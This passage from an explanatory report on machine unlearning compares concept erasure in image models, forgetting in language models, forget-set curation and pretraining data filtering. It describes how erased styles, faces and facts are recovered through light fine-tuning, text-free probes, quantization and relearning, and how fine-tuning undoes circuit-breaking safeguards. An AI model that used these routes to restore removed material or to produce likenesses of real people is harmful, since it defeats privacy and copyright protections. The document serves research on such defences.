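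*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) also reports that the model correctly explained who Harry Potter was when asked in Russian. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) concludes in its subtitle that removing Harry Potter from a language model "is harder than reported". *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) documents a different failure, in which the model denied that J.K. Rowling wrote the series and credited one of the novels to someone called Chris Moriarty. A songwriter who wants a chatbot to stop reciting her lyrics probably doesn't want it to credit them to someone else.

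The experiment is also a favourable case, because the novels are full of distinctive invented words to replace, while a love song, for example, may have none. Eldan and Russinovich suspected that the invented words had helped, and doubted that the method would transfer easily to non-fiction. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later got better results with machine-written textbook passages about the series than with excerpts from the novels.

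### Copyrighted characters in models that read pictures

Kwon, Yun and Kim (2026), in *Erase Persona, Forget Lore*, built a benchmark for unlearning copyrighted characters and logos in models that take pictures as input and answer in text. To avoid using anyone's intellectual property, they invented 20 characters and logos, generated pictures of them in different settings and styles, and taught them to two models by fine-tuning. They then made the models unlearn 5% of this material.

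The table gives results for the larger model, with 7 billion parameters. Forgetting is the share of key facts missing from the model's answers about the forgotten material. Fluency measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely its answers about the remaining characters and logos match the correct ones.

| Method | Forgetting | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 82% | 51 |
| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original model on other material | 72% | 52 |
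| NPO | 43% | 61 |
| Training to prefer refusals | 11% | 72 |
| Gradient ascent plus ordinary training on other material | 8% | 54 |

No method did well on both measures. Scores on two general tests of picture understanding did not fall meaningfully after unlearning, so the damage was mostly local. But when the researchers raised the share to be forgotten to 20%, gradient ascent and NPO removed everything they were meant to and also reduced fluency to zero.

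Kwon and colleagues conclude that the weaker methods teach the model superficial refusals. Their own figures make this doubtful, since a model that still gives 89% of the key facts can't be refusing very often. A better-supported finding is that gradient ascent worked better on questions that named the character than on questions that showed a picture of it. It weakened the link from the name to the facts more than the link from the picture to the facts.

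### Steering an image model away from a concept

Image models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. To do this, the model predicts which part of the current picture is noise, usually once with the user's prompt and once without. The difference between the two predictions shows the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which uses this difference to push the other way. The goal is a new model that generates a picture x with probability

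P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here c is the concept, P_old(c | x) is how strongly the old model associates the picture x with c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Pictures that strongly resemble Rutkowski's style would become less likely, and other pictures would stay about as likely as before.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for every possible picture. But by Bayes' rule, the effect of the concept on the probability corresponds to the difference between the two noise predictions. The developer can therefore train the new model towards a target that *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) writes as

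target = ε(x, t) − η · [ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

where ε(x, t) is the old model's noise prediction at step t without a prompt, and ε(x, c, t) is its prediction with the concept as the prompt. If the prediction for one point in the picture is 0.5 without Rutkowski's name and 0.8 with it, and η is 1, the target is 0.2. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the old model.
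2. The copy makes both predictions for a partly noisy picture.
3. The developer combines them into the target.
4. The new model learns to predict the target when it receives the artist's name.

To erase an artist's style with ESD, a developer needs only the artist's name, not any pictures. This suits complaints that arrive after training, but it works only if the model associates the name with the style. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), developers erase artists' styles with a version of ESD that changes only the layers connecting the prompt to the picture. Another version changes the remaining layers and is meant for content such as nudity, which can appear without anyone asking for it.

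### Editing the link between words and pictures

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training steps. An image model uses matrices to turn the text encoder's numbers for each phrase into signals that influence different parts of the picture. UCE replaces such a matrix with a new one that produces a harmless phrase's signals when given the unwanted phrase.

*Empty SPACE* (2026) divides the calculation into three parts. In the usual notation, the developer chooses W to minimize

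Σ ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖² + λ ‖W − W_old‖²

The first sum covers the phrases to erase. It pulls the signal for each unwanted phrase c_i, such as "Greg Rutkowski", towards the old signal for a substitute c_i*, such as "art". The second sum covers phrases whose signals should stay the same, perhaps the names of other fantasy painters. The last term keeps the whole matrix close to the old one and guarantees that the problem has a solution:

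W = W_old · (Σ c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ c_j c_jᵀ + λI) · (Σ c_i c_iᵀ + Σ c_j c_jᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and ᵀ marks a transposed list of numbers. A computer can evaluate this formula directly. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) presents its explicit list of phrases to preserve as the main advance over an earlier method, TIME, because the list lets a developer edit several concepts with less interference.

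A developer who receives many complaints may still need to erase more concepts than a method can handle. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes MACE, an extension of UCE that can erase up to 100 concepts together but needs separate training for each one. Far more than 100 artists presumably opted out of training before Stable Diffusion 3.

### Erased concepts that came back

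ESD and UCE work well on ordinary prompts. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested whether the erased concepts were gone. They erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including churches, parachutes and French horns, then lightly fine-tuned the model in two ways. A separate classifier checked whether the pictures showed the right object.

| | Before erasure | After erasure | After the first kind of fine-tuning | After the second kind |
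|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

In the timed case, recovery took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. Five painters' styles also returned. ESD had lowered the average match between the pictures and a description of the style from 0.219 to 0.093, and the first kind of fine-tuning raised it back to 0.217.

UCE also erased less to begin with. The model still drew recognizable golf balls in 68.5% of cases after UCE was used to erase them.

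Liu and Zhang infer that the methods hid the concepts without eliminating them. The second kind of fine-tuning is weak evidence for this because it uses example pictures of the object, which can teach a model new concepts. A fair comparison would include a model that had never learned about parachutes, but the study has none. The paper describes the first kind as using the erased model's own predictions, which would be better evidence, but the notation doesn't make clear whether it also uses the original model.

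In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of Van Gogh's style in versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which different methods had erased it. They ran seven recovery tests without further fine-tuning. Six used prompts or similar text signals, and the seventh used no text. The table shows how often the style appeared after an ordinary prompt and in the test without text.

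| Method | Ordinary prompt | Test without text |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 76% | 76% |
| ESD | 2% | 60% |
| MACE | 4% | 72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% |

The other earlier methods scored between 70% and 74% in the last column, and the untouched model scored 76%, so most erasures had barely affected the result. After erasure with STEREO, which trains a model against a series of disguised prompts, the style reappeared in at most 4% of attempts in the six text-based tests, but in 46% of attempts without text.

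Faces were harder to erase than styles. After erasure with ESD, the model still produced Taylor Swift's face in 38% of attempts with an ordinary prompt and in 96% in the test without text. STEREO reduced the first figure to zero but the second only to 94%. The songwriter is presumably less famous than Swift, so the model may have learned less about her face, but these results give her little reason to expect that erasing her name would also remove her likeness.

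### Why the material survives

A common explanation for most of these results is that the update changes how the model gets from a particular request to the unwanted material, but leaves in place much of what the model learned about that material. The clearest case is UCE, which changes the signals the model derives from the words "Van Gogh" but not the layers that produce swirling skies.

Xiang and colleagues found direct evidence for this when they tested parts of their own method. When they trained the model only on predictions made with a prompt, the test without text still recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of attempts. Training only on predictions made without a prompt reduced this to 2%. When they applied the full method but changed only the type of matrix that UCE edits, recovery was 46%. It was zero when they changed all the attention layers, including those that link different parts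 of the picture to each other.

Evidence from text models supports the same conclusion, though less directly. The Harry Potter model had been fine-tuned on English text, and a question in Russian elicited information it still retained. Gradient ascent and NPO likewise lower the probability of particular answers after particular prompts, but neither objective requires the model to lose information that other prompts could elicit.

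Further training can also restore forgotten text, which researchers call relearning. In the token-level filtering experiment, restoring an ability took far less text after unlearning than after filtering. Eldan and Russinovich expected their method to remove some harmless facts about the novels, such as those in encyclopedia articles, and assumed that a little fine-tuning on related material would restore them. If that is as easy as they thought, someone could probably also restore some of what the method was meant to remove.

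Quantization could undo some of the unlearning without anyone intending it. Developers and users often round a model's parameters to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Unlearning tends to use small updates, because large ones damage the model. If an update moves a parameter from 0.3712 to 0.3719 and the software then rounds to two digits, both values become 0.37 and the change is lost. How much forgotten material returns depends on the size of the updates and the coarseness of the rounding, so a developer should test the model both before and after rounding.

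But easy recovery doesn't always show that a model kept the material. Anyone with a few photographs of the songwriter can teach her face to an image model that has never seen her. Even a model retrained from scratch without her pictures would therefore fail a test that uses such photographs. Testers could tell how much the erased model had kept only by comparing it with the retrained one.

### How far newer methods have improved

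VisualErase addresses the likely cause more directly than earlier methods did. The developer makes pairs of pictures that differ mainly in the concept, such as a photograph of Swift and an edited copy with the face of an invented woman. The model then learns to turn a noisy version of the first picture into the second, with and without a prompt. Another training term keeps its other predictions close to those of the original model.

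The method removed Van Gogh's style in all seven tests and reduced recovery of Swift's face to 8% or less. Xiang and colleagues inspected the pictures behind the 8% and the two other prompt-based results above zero, and say none of them looked like her. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the Van Gogh version scored 14.7, compared with 14.0 for the original model and 15.8 for STEREO. Training took 14 minutes on one GPU.

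These results are impressive, but they come from the method's developers, who also designed the test without text. The Van Gogh percentages appear to be based on about 50 attempts each, so a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The main experiments don't include the light fine-tuning that reversed ESD and UCE. Until someone else runs that test, it is unclear whether VisualErase has removed the ability or only blocked more ways of reaching it.

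Some researchers have tried to block fine-tuning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes IMMA, which adjusts a model's parameters in advance to make it harder for users to teach it unwanted concepts. This could help the songwriter even if she wasn't in the model's training data, but it would have to withstand people who can change the parameters freely.

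Stronger erasure still tends to reduce output quality. *Obliviate* (2026) erases concepts from newer image models that build a picture piece by piece, as a language model writes text. Stronger erasure generally removed more of the concept, but image quality fell sharply on one of the three models, EMU3-Gen.

Progress is harder to judge for text models. NPO clearly beat gradient ascent on TOFU, and Zhang and colleagues used it to make a model forget 90% of TOFU's invented authors after tuning the balance between forgetting and retaining. But on the larger model in the benchmark of invented characters, NPO forgot about half as much as gradient ascent. Kwon and colleagues describe their version of NPO without a retain term, which may explain part of the difference. Both benchmarks train the model on invented material shortly before unlearning, so neither shows how well NPO would work on a real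 song that the model was trained on hundreds of times during pretraining.

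## Turning a complaint into a list of data to forget

Researchers who test unlearning usually have the forget set before they start. In TOFU, for example, the researchers were the ones who taught the model about the invented authors, so they know exactly what it has to forget. The songwriter's complaint contains her name and perhaps some song titles. Before the company can run most unlearning methods or retrain from scratch, someone there has to turn the complaint into a list of passages or documents.

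### How CleanSlate tests a list

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, call this step forget set curation, and built a benchmark called CleanSlate to study it. CleanSlate contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, most of them from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. A test works as follows:

1. The researchers cut every work into overlapping passages of 200 characters and measure which ones the model can complete.
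2. They choose 50 works that the model can partly recite and treat them as the request.
3. A search method receives the text of those works and returns a forget set.
4. An unlearning method changes the model using that forget set.
5. The researchers repeat the measurement on the 50 requested works and on all the others.

In the first and last steps, the model sees the first half of a passage, x, and the researchers calculate the probability that it would continue with exactly the second half, z:

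P(z | x) = P(z₁ | x) · P(z₂ | x, z₁) · P(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) · …

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the tokens of the second half. A passage counts as extractable if this probability is at least 0.001. At that threshold, a user who tried 1,000 times would have about a 63% chance of getting the exact wording at least once. A hundred characters are roughly 25 tokens, so to reach the threshold the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 76% on average.

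A passage can pass this test even if the model never trained on it. The Weeknd released "Drive" after the developers had trained two of the models, but both gave high probabilities to passages from its chorus in which the second half nearly repeats the first.

### Where a song appears in the training data

A work's corpus footprint is all the text in the training data that helps a model reproduce it. Jha and colleagues measured part of the footprint of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a fairly small corpus for midtraining, a shorter training stage after the main pretraining run. Exact matches of at least five words covered 94.2% of the lyrics and came from at least 147 documents. Across the sources they examined, the song appeared in a Python file on GitHub, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a review of a sandwich and a page of pickup lines.

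Some five-word matches are coincidences, because lyrics contain many ordinary phrases. But matches of at least 25 words covered 56.4% of the song, which coincidence can't easily explain. The method also misses copies, because a difference in capitalization or an extra space breaks a match. The median work in CleanSlate had matches in 119 documents, and one had matches in 45,338.

Copies spread quickly. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on 31 December 2024. Common Crawl's archive for January 2025 already contained matches of at least 50 words for every part of the lyrics, and some stretches appeared at least 10,000 times.

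New songs can also contain older text. In a corpus that predates The Weeknd's "Red Terror", seven-word matches covered about 20% of the song because it quotes a poem from 1910. Deleting those matches removes a poem that The Weeknd didn't write, but keeping them may leave the model able to complete those lines of the song.

### What keyword search achieved

One of the search methods was BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks text by the words it shares with the request, giving rare words more weight. The researchers used it to search about 11% of a pretraining corpus, limited to subjects such as entertainment and literature. They then applied SimNPO, a simpler variant of NPO, to six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

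On average, the number of extractable passages fell by 21.4% for the requested works and by 23.4% for works that nobody had asked to suppress. Searching the midtraining corpus for exact strings gave similar reductions of 21.6% and 26.2%. Results varied widely between models. On the largest, OLMo 3 32B, keyword search reduced the number by 43.1% for requested works and 30.8% for others, while on OLMo 3 7B neither reduction exceeded 3%.

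The same forget sets worked very differently with other unlearning methods, which suggests that the search's partial coverage of the corpus wasn't the only problem. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a copy of itself in which the correct next token has a lower score, and RMU disrupts the model's internal signals when it reads the forget set. The table gives averages for three of the smaller models. It also includes a test in which the researchers skipped the search and used the test passages from the requested works as the forget set.

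| Forget set | Unlearning method | Reduction, requested works | Reduction, other works | Change on general tests, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
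| Test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

Keyword search therefore found enough text for UNDIAL to suppress nearly all the requested passages, but it was hard to do this without also suppressing everyone else's passages.

### Why the exact text didn't solve the problem

Using the test passages as the data to forget removes any doubt about whether the search found the right text. Unlearning them with SimNPO reduced extractable passages by 99.4% for requested works across all six models, but also by 86.3% for other works. Scores on six general tests fell by 5.5 percentage points on average, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 37.6 points on a test of difficult reasoning. The models also answered fewer factual questions about the songs and books, although a request to stop reciting a work doesn't require the model to forget what happens in it.

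Jha and colleagues attribute the effect on other works partly to shared text, since the phrases that support one song often support others. The retain data may also have contributed. The researchers used Wikipedia text, so nothing in the unlearning process encouraged the model to keep other songs, and it may have learned to avoid lyrics in general. Including other songs in the retain data might have reduced the damage, but the researchers didn't test this.

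A company might welcome some of this damage, because most of the other works are songs whose owners could complain next. But if the company wanted its chatbot to keep reciting public-domain poems, fulfilling one songwriter's request could remove that ability.

### Lists that are too short or too long

A list of data to forget can leave out material that the model learned, or include material that the model should keep or never learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested both errors on 20 of TOFU's invented authors. For each author, they taught the model ten facts and asked for only five to be removed. In a second test, they added to the request five facts that the model had never seen.

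After 60 steps of gradient ascent on the incomplete list, the average probability of the correct answer had fallen from almost 1 to 0.31 for the requested facts. It was 0.62 for the omitted facts about the same authors and 0.66 for facts about other authors. The model forgot the omitted facts hardly more than it forgot facts about other authors, so forgetting five facts about a person did not spread to the other five. With the over-inclusive list, the average probability for facts about other authors dropped to 0.41.

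Kim and colleagues explain the extra damage with an approximation for a single step of gradient ascent:

change in loss on other data ≈ η · ⟨g_F, g_D⟩

η is the step size, g_F is the gradient for the forget set F, g_D is the gradient for the other data, and the brackets measure how far the two gradients point in the same direction. This overlap was small for facts the model knew but much larger for facts it had never learned, apparently because there was no specific memory to weaken and the update changed more general abilities instead.

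If lyrics behave the same way, the songwriter could make matters worse by listing her whole catalogue when the model has memorised only three songs, and she has no way to know which three. But small gaps within a text may matter less than missing texts. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) found that hiding up to about 30% of the forget data barely affected unlearning.

Kim and colleagues propose building the list from the model's answers. They question the model about a person, follow up on each answer, and keep the claims that the model repeats consistently. The list can include false claims, which would help someone like Holmen, whose supposed crimes probably didn't appear in any document. But the method doesn't identify the documents behind a claim, so a developer couldn't use the list to choose which documents to remove before retraining from scratch.

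The original text may not make the best forget set anyway, as Zhu and colleagues found with the Harry Potter novels.

### People with several names and many photographs

A list made by searching for a person's name will include data about namesakes and miss data that uses a nickname. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) counted pictures of celebrities in the English part of LAION's data, which Stability AI used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. They found 172 pictures of the actor Thandiwe Newton under that name and 12,177 under "Thandie Newton". A developer that searched only for the first spelling would have missed almost 99% of these pictures.

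Captions are also unreliable. On average, only 60% of the pictures whose captions named a person or artist actually showed that person or that artist's style. Captions that fail to name a person in the picture may be a more common problem. When the researchers used face recognition to look for ten celebrities in 100,000 random pictures, only six of the 120 matches had the celebrity's name in the caption.

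Verma and colleagues consider the omission small because the unnamed matches were a tiny share of the dataset. But someone who wants her face removed needs to know what share of her own pictures was missed. Some of the matches may be lookalikes, since the 51 unnamed matches for Abraham Lincoln would imply more than a million such pictures in the full dataset. Even so, the test suggests that a caption search could miss most photographs of a famous person.

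A developer could use face recognition instead, if the songwriter supplied reference photographs. But *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that such tools make mistakes and can be expensive to run on a large dataset. The developer would also have to decide whether to delete family photographs and pictures in which she stands in the background. Of 706 pictures of Cacee Cobb, one of the celebrities Verma and colleagues studied, only six showed her alone. Stable Diffusion drew her poorly despite the 706 pictures, so group photographs may teach a model less about a face than their number suggests.

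Facts about a person are connected to each other too. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) taught image-reading models about 60 invented people, including their faces, documents and relationships, and then made the models unlearn five of them. In one case, accuracy on direct questions about the five fell from 99% to 45%, while accuracy on questions that combined several clues rose from 71% to 76%. The forget set contained the direct questions and answers, and unlearning those did not remove the connections between the facts.

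### Styles have no document boundary

Rutkowski could give a developer a list of his paintings, but his style also appears in other people's imitations and in pictures that users generated with his name. Similar pictures also come from painters who influenced him and from others who paint similar dragons. A developer could score every picture by its similarity to his work, but reasonable people could choose different cutoffs. Verma and colleagues found that their model for comparing styles separated artists less clearly than their face model separated people.

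*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) shows the same choice for text. Its forget sets include all the books by some authors but only particular books by others. If a complaint concerns one novel, deleting only that novel leaves the author's style in the other books, while deleting all of the author's books goes further than the complaint requires.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of the listed examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept they represent. When the target is a painting style, the listed paintings are only a sample of it, so the list doesn't have to be complete if the unlearning method generalises well from it. If developers instead retrain without the listed paintings, the new model can still learn the style from any imitation left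 off the list.

### Searching before training

If the songwriter complains before training, the developer still has to find her lyrics in the corpus, but it can use better tools than keyword search. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) converts every run of four words into a number, keeps a selection of these numbers, and records where each one occurs. A copied passage produces matching numbers in the same order and with nearly the same spacing.

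The researchers tested the program on passages of about half a page that they had slightly altered and hidden in unrelated text. The program also had to reject reworded documents that contained no long copied passage. It ranked a real copy above a false one at least 99% of the time in all three collections. BM25 did so 58% of the time at best, though the researchers had designed the false matches to mislead keyword searches like it. Searching more than 50 million web pages took under half a second per request.

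A quotation of one or two lines is harder to find than half a page, because the program ignores chains with fewer than five matching numbers. It can also miss different versions of a work. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of old Polish texts, reports that a clean transcription and a scan of another edition may share too little exact text for literal matching. Missing these versions matters because near-copies contribute about 80% as much to memorisation as exact copies, according to earlier research cited in *Merlin* (2026).

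But a developer can search more broadly before training than it can for unlearning. Suppose it deletes 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each because they might quote one of the songwriter's songs. The model never trains on those documents, which make up less than 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token training set. In unlearning, by contrast, each wrongly listed passage can push the model away from something it should keep. Some developers already accept false positives when they clean their data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes this for a search that removes duplicates from an entire pretraining corpus.

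The developer could also delete only the quoted lines and keep the rest of each page, which would preserve the newspaper report about the flash mob. To remove the songwriter's face, it would have to recognise her in unlabelled photographs, and to remove Rutkowski's style, it would have to decide which pictures count as examples of it. An earlier complaint would not make either list easier to write.

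## Whether removing the data holds better for a narrow target

Suppose the songwriter complains before training, and the developer finds and deletes every copy of her lyrics and most photographs of her. The fourth premise of the usual case is that this would hold better than repairing the finished model. Researchers have good evidence for that when the target is a whole field of knowledge, but the evidence is more mixed for a single song, person or style, because the model can learn the same thing from data the developer kept, and users can teach it afterwards.

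### Filtering out a whole field

The strongest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text without documents about dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training run. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 documents about dangerous biology. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training can withstand.

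One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal signals when it processes text about the unwanted subject. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid this safeguard, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology. This is a practical advantage of filtering, since many businesses fine-tune models on their own documents.

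The filtered models still answered questions well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such passages.

Filtering probably works well here because skill in a field depends on thousands of separate facts, and someone who wants to restore the skill has to find texts that contain them. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that getting good data would be an attacker's main obstacle, and notes that its attack dataset and tests together cost over $200,000 to make.

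### Why filtering looked weaker in DETER

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether filtering works better when the developer also pushes the model away from the unwanted subject during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models of up to 1 billion parameters. They removed the most medical documents, 20% of the training text, and then took one step of gradient ascent on some of those documents after every 50 ordinary training steps.

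To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical research papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how much text this took for the largest models. RMU is the unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal signals.

| Method | Tokens of medical text needed | Compared with the document filter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
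| Document filter, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filter for individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filter with gradient ascent during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model trained on filtered data, which increased its resistance by about half. Their results therefore don't show whether filtering beats unlearning. The experiment on token-level filtering compared the two more directly, and filtering was 13 times as resistant as unlearning.

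The document filter itself did surprisingly badly. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million. Several differences between the experiments probably contributed:

- Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next token of a medical paper. A model can improve at this quickly by picking up the vocabulary and layout of such papers. *Deep Ignorance* tested specific facts, which a model is unlikely to pick up that way.
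- The unfiltered model in *DETER* was an easier target to catch up with. It was smaller and had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, compared with about 80 in *Deep Ignorance*.
- The document filter left a good deal of medicine in the remaining text. Before any fine-tuning, it had worsened the model's predictions of correct medical answers less than half as much as the token filter had.

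Resistance therefore depends heavily on the test. Even the best method in *DETER* failed after the attacker supplied 0.01% as much text as was used in pretraining, and Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every method eventually failed.

With their method, the developer still trains on the disputed documents, though in reverse, so it isn't strictly removal and would not satisfy a songwriter who objects to any use of her songs. As with a filter, the developer also needs the songs before training begins.

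### Three routes back to the material

A model needs far less text to relearn a song than to relearn a field of knowledge. One of the songwriter's songs is about 400 tokens long, so anyone with a copy of the lyrics has everything needed to teach it to a model. The number of tokens an attacker needs is a poor measure of how well removal protects the songwriter. It is more useful to ask how the lyrics could reach a model's output after the developer has deleted them from the training data.

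A user might get the model to output something it learned from the deleted items, which is extraction. The model might also produce the material by generalizing from the remaining data, such as near-copies or similar pictures. Or somebody might train the finished model on samples of the material, which is relearning, although that term fits loosely when the model never learned the material.

Removing the data prevents extraction if the developer deleted all of it. It can't prevent relearning, which happens after the developer has finished. Its effect on generalization depends on what else is in the data.

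| Target | Extraction | Generalization from the remaining data | Relearning from samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics | Closed | Mostly closed if the developer also deletes near-copies | Open, but the user must already have the lyrics |
| Private fact | Closed | Closed unless other data reveal the fact | Open, but the user must already know the fact |
| Face | Closed | Partly open | Open to anyone with about 20 photographs |
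| Artist's style | Closed for the artist's own paintings | Open | Open to anyone with a few dozen paintings or fewer |

### Song lyrics

The retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues comes close to a direct test of removal for text. When they deleted only exact copies of the memorised passages, the retrained model could still complete about 40% of the passages. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared any five consecutive tokens with a passage, it could complete about 1%.

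The stricter filter discarded 31% of the training text, compared with 0.05% for a filter that removed only exact copies. But it had to cover all 151,598 passages that the 1.6-billion-parameter model had memorised, about 7.6 million tokens in total. That is nearly 500 times as much text as the songwriter's 40 songs, so a filter for her songs alone should discard far less.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the test for exact copies with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 210 billion tokens of training text. The model still completed 74.4% of the 1,000 passages they had removed. This may be because the passages that models memorise include many software licences and other boilerplate, such as a copyright notice dated 2013. Deleting that notice presumably leaves many others that differ only in the year.

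Lyrics vary less than licence notices, but they still appear in altered and partial copies, as "Never Gonna Give You Up" did in a newspaper report and a sandwich review. A developer should expect some of a popular song to survive if it deletes only exact copies, and very little if it also deletes partial matches.

A simple calculation shows why a verse is hard to produce without having seen it. Suppose a model has never seen a 100-token verse and gives each correct token a probability of one in four, which is generous for original lyrics. The probability of the whole verse is then

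(1/4)^100 ≈ 6 × 10^−61

No realistic number of attempts makes up for information missing from the training data. The user has to supply it in the prompt or through further training.

Liu and colleagues showed how little further training this takes. They chose texts too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a news article and part of a blog post, each about 250 tokens long, and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text. In one test, they replaced about half the tokens in each copy with random ones, yet a model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original word for word. A search for long matching passages would have found nothing suspicious in the fine-tuning data.

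But someone needs the original text to make damaged copies of it, as Liu and colleagues point out about cutting a passage into fragments. Someone who trains a model this way to recite the songwriter's chorus therefore gets back only words they already had. They could share the model, but sharing the lyrics would be simpler.

Damaged copies can also arise without an attacker. Fans post excerpts and misheard lyrics, which together may still contain most of a song. Larger models were generally better at piecing a text together from such copies, so a frontier model might need more thorough deletion than the models in the retraining experiment did. However, in that experiment, the share of deleted passages that survived stayed fairly stable as the models grew from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

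Removal has an advantage over unlearning when someone has only part of a text. If a developer has used unlearning to suppress two of the songwriter's albums, fine-tuning the model on the first might also bring back lyrics from the second, because the model may still hold them. A model that never trained on the second album has no lyrics from it to recover. This advantage hardly matters for published lyrics, which anyone can look up, but it could matter a great deal for private letters or an unreleased album that leaked online.

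### Private facts

The fourth premise is strongest for a fact like Susan's phone number. If the developer deletes every copy, nobody can extract the number, and nobody can teach it to the model without already knowing it. Someone who knows only the area code still has ten million possible numbers, and the retrained model can't help narrow them down unless the remaining data contain a clue.

Unlearning Susan's number is less safe than removing it from the training data, because an attacker could fine-tune the model on other records from the same address book and might recover the number. If the number had been removed, the same fine-tuning would teach the model what such records look like but not Susan's number.

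*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering may work against precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, but not against general tendencies such as toxic language. A phone number that appears in two or three documents is an almost perfect example of such precise knowledge.

Removing the data works less well for facts that a model can infer from other facts, such as a diagnosis inferred from someone's age and address. Removal might even have made things worse for Holmen. If OpenAI had deleted every true statement about him from the training data, the model would have had even less information that contradicted the invented story.

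And if a chatbot can search the web, Susan's number may still be one search away.

### Faces and characters

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes the CommonCanvas image models, which were trained on about 70 million Creative Commons images with machine-written captions and can draw Mickey Mouse. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that one of them also draws recognisable versions of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man.

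The paper states that the training images include no copyrighted imagery of these characters. If so, the model must have assembled the characters from unrelated pictures. But the paper also prints a picture of Mickey Mouse and one of Spider-Man, both captioned as coming from the dataset. This is possible because a photographer can put a Creative Commons licence on a snapshot of a toy or of someone in costume. The licence covers the photograph, but it doesn't grant permission on behalf of the company that owns the character.

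CommonCanvas selected images by licence and did not remove particular characters, so it doesn't test what would happen if someone deleted every picture of Mickey Mouse and retrained the model. It does show that a character can remain in the training data through pictures taken by people who don't own the character. Deleting only Disney's own images would leave those pictures in place.

The songwriter's face would remain in the data in much the same way. Deleting her publicity photographs would leave pictures that fans took at concerts, many without her name in the caption. The developer may not need to find them all, though, because a model may learn little about a face from group photographs, as Cacee Cobb's case suggests. If a developer deletes most of the clear portraits, the few it misses may not be enough for the model to learn a face.

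Relearning is a bigger problem for faces. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable image models adapted to depict real people. Most of the creators used LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Such an add-on can be made from as few as 20 pictures in about 15 minutes, on a consumer computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

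Some of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The original models had probably learned little about their faces, so deleting their photographs from the training data would have made almost no difference.

The comparison with lyrics fails here because someone who trains a model on 20 photographs of the songwriter gets something they didn't have before. They can make unlimited new pictures of her in places she never went and poses she never struck. Of 2,000 such models that Hawkins and colleagues examined in detail, 96% depicted women, and many had descriptions indicating that their creators intended them for sexual images.

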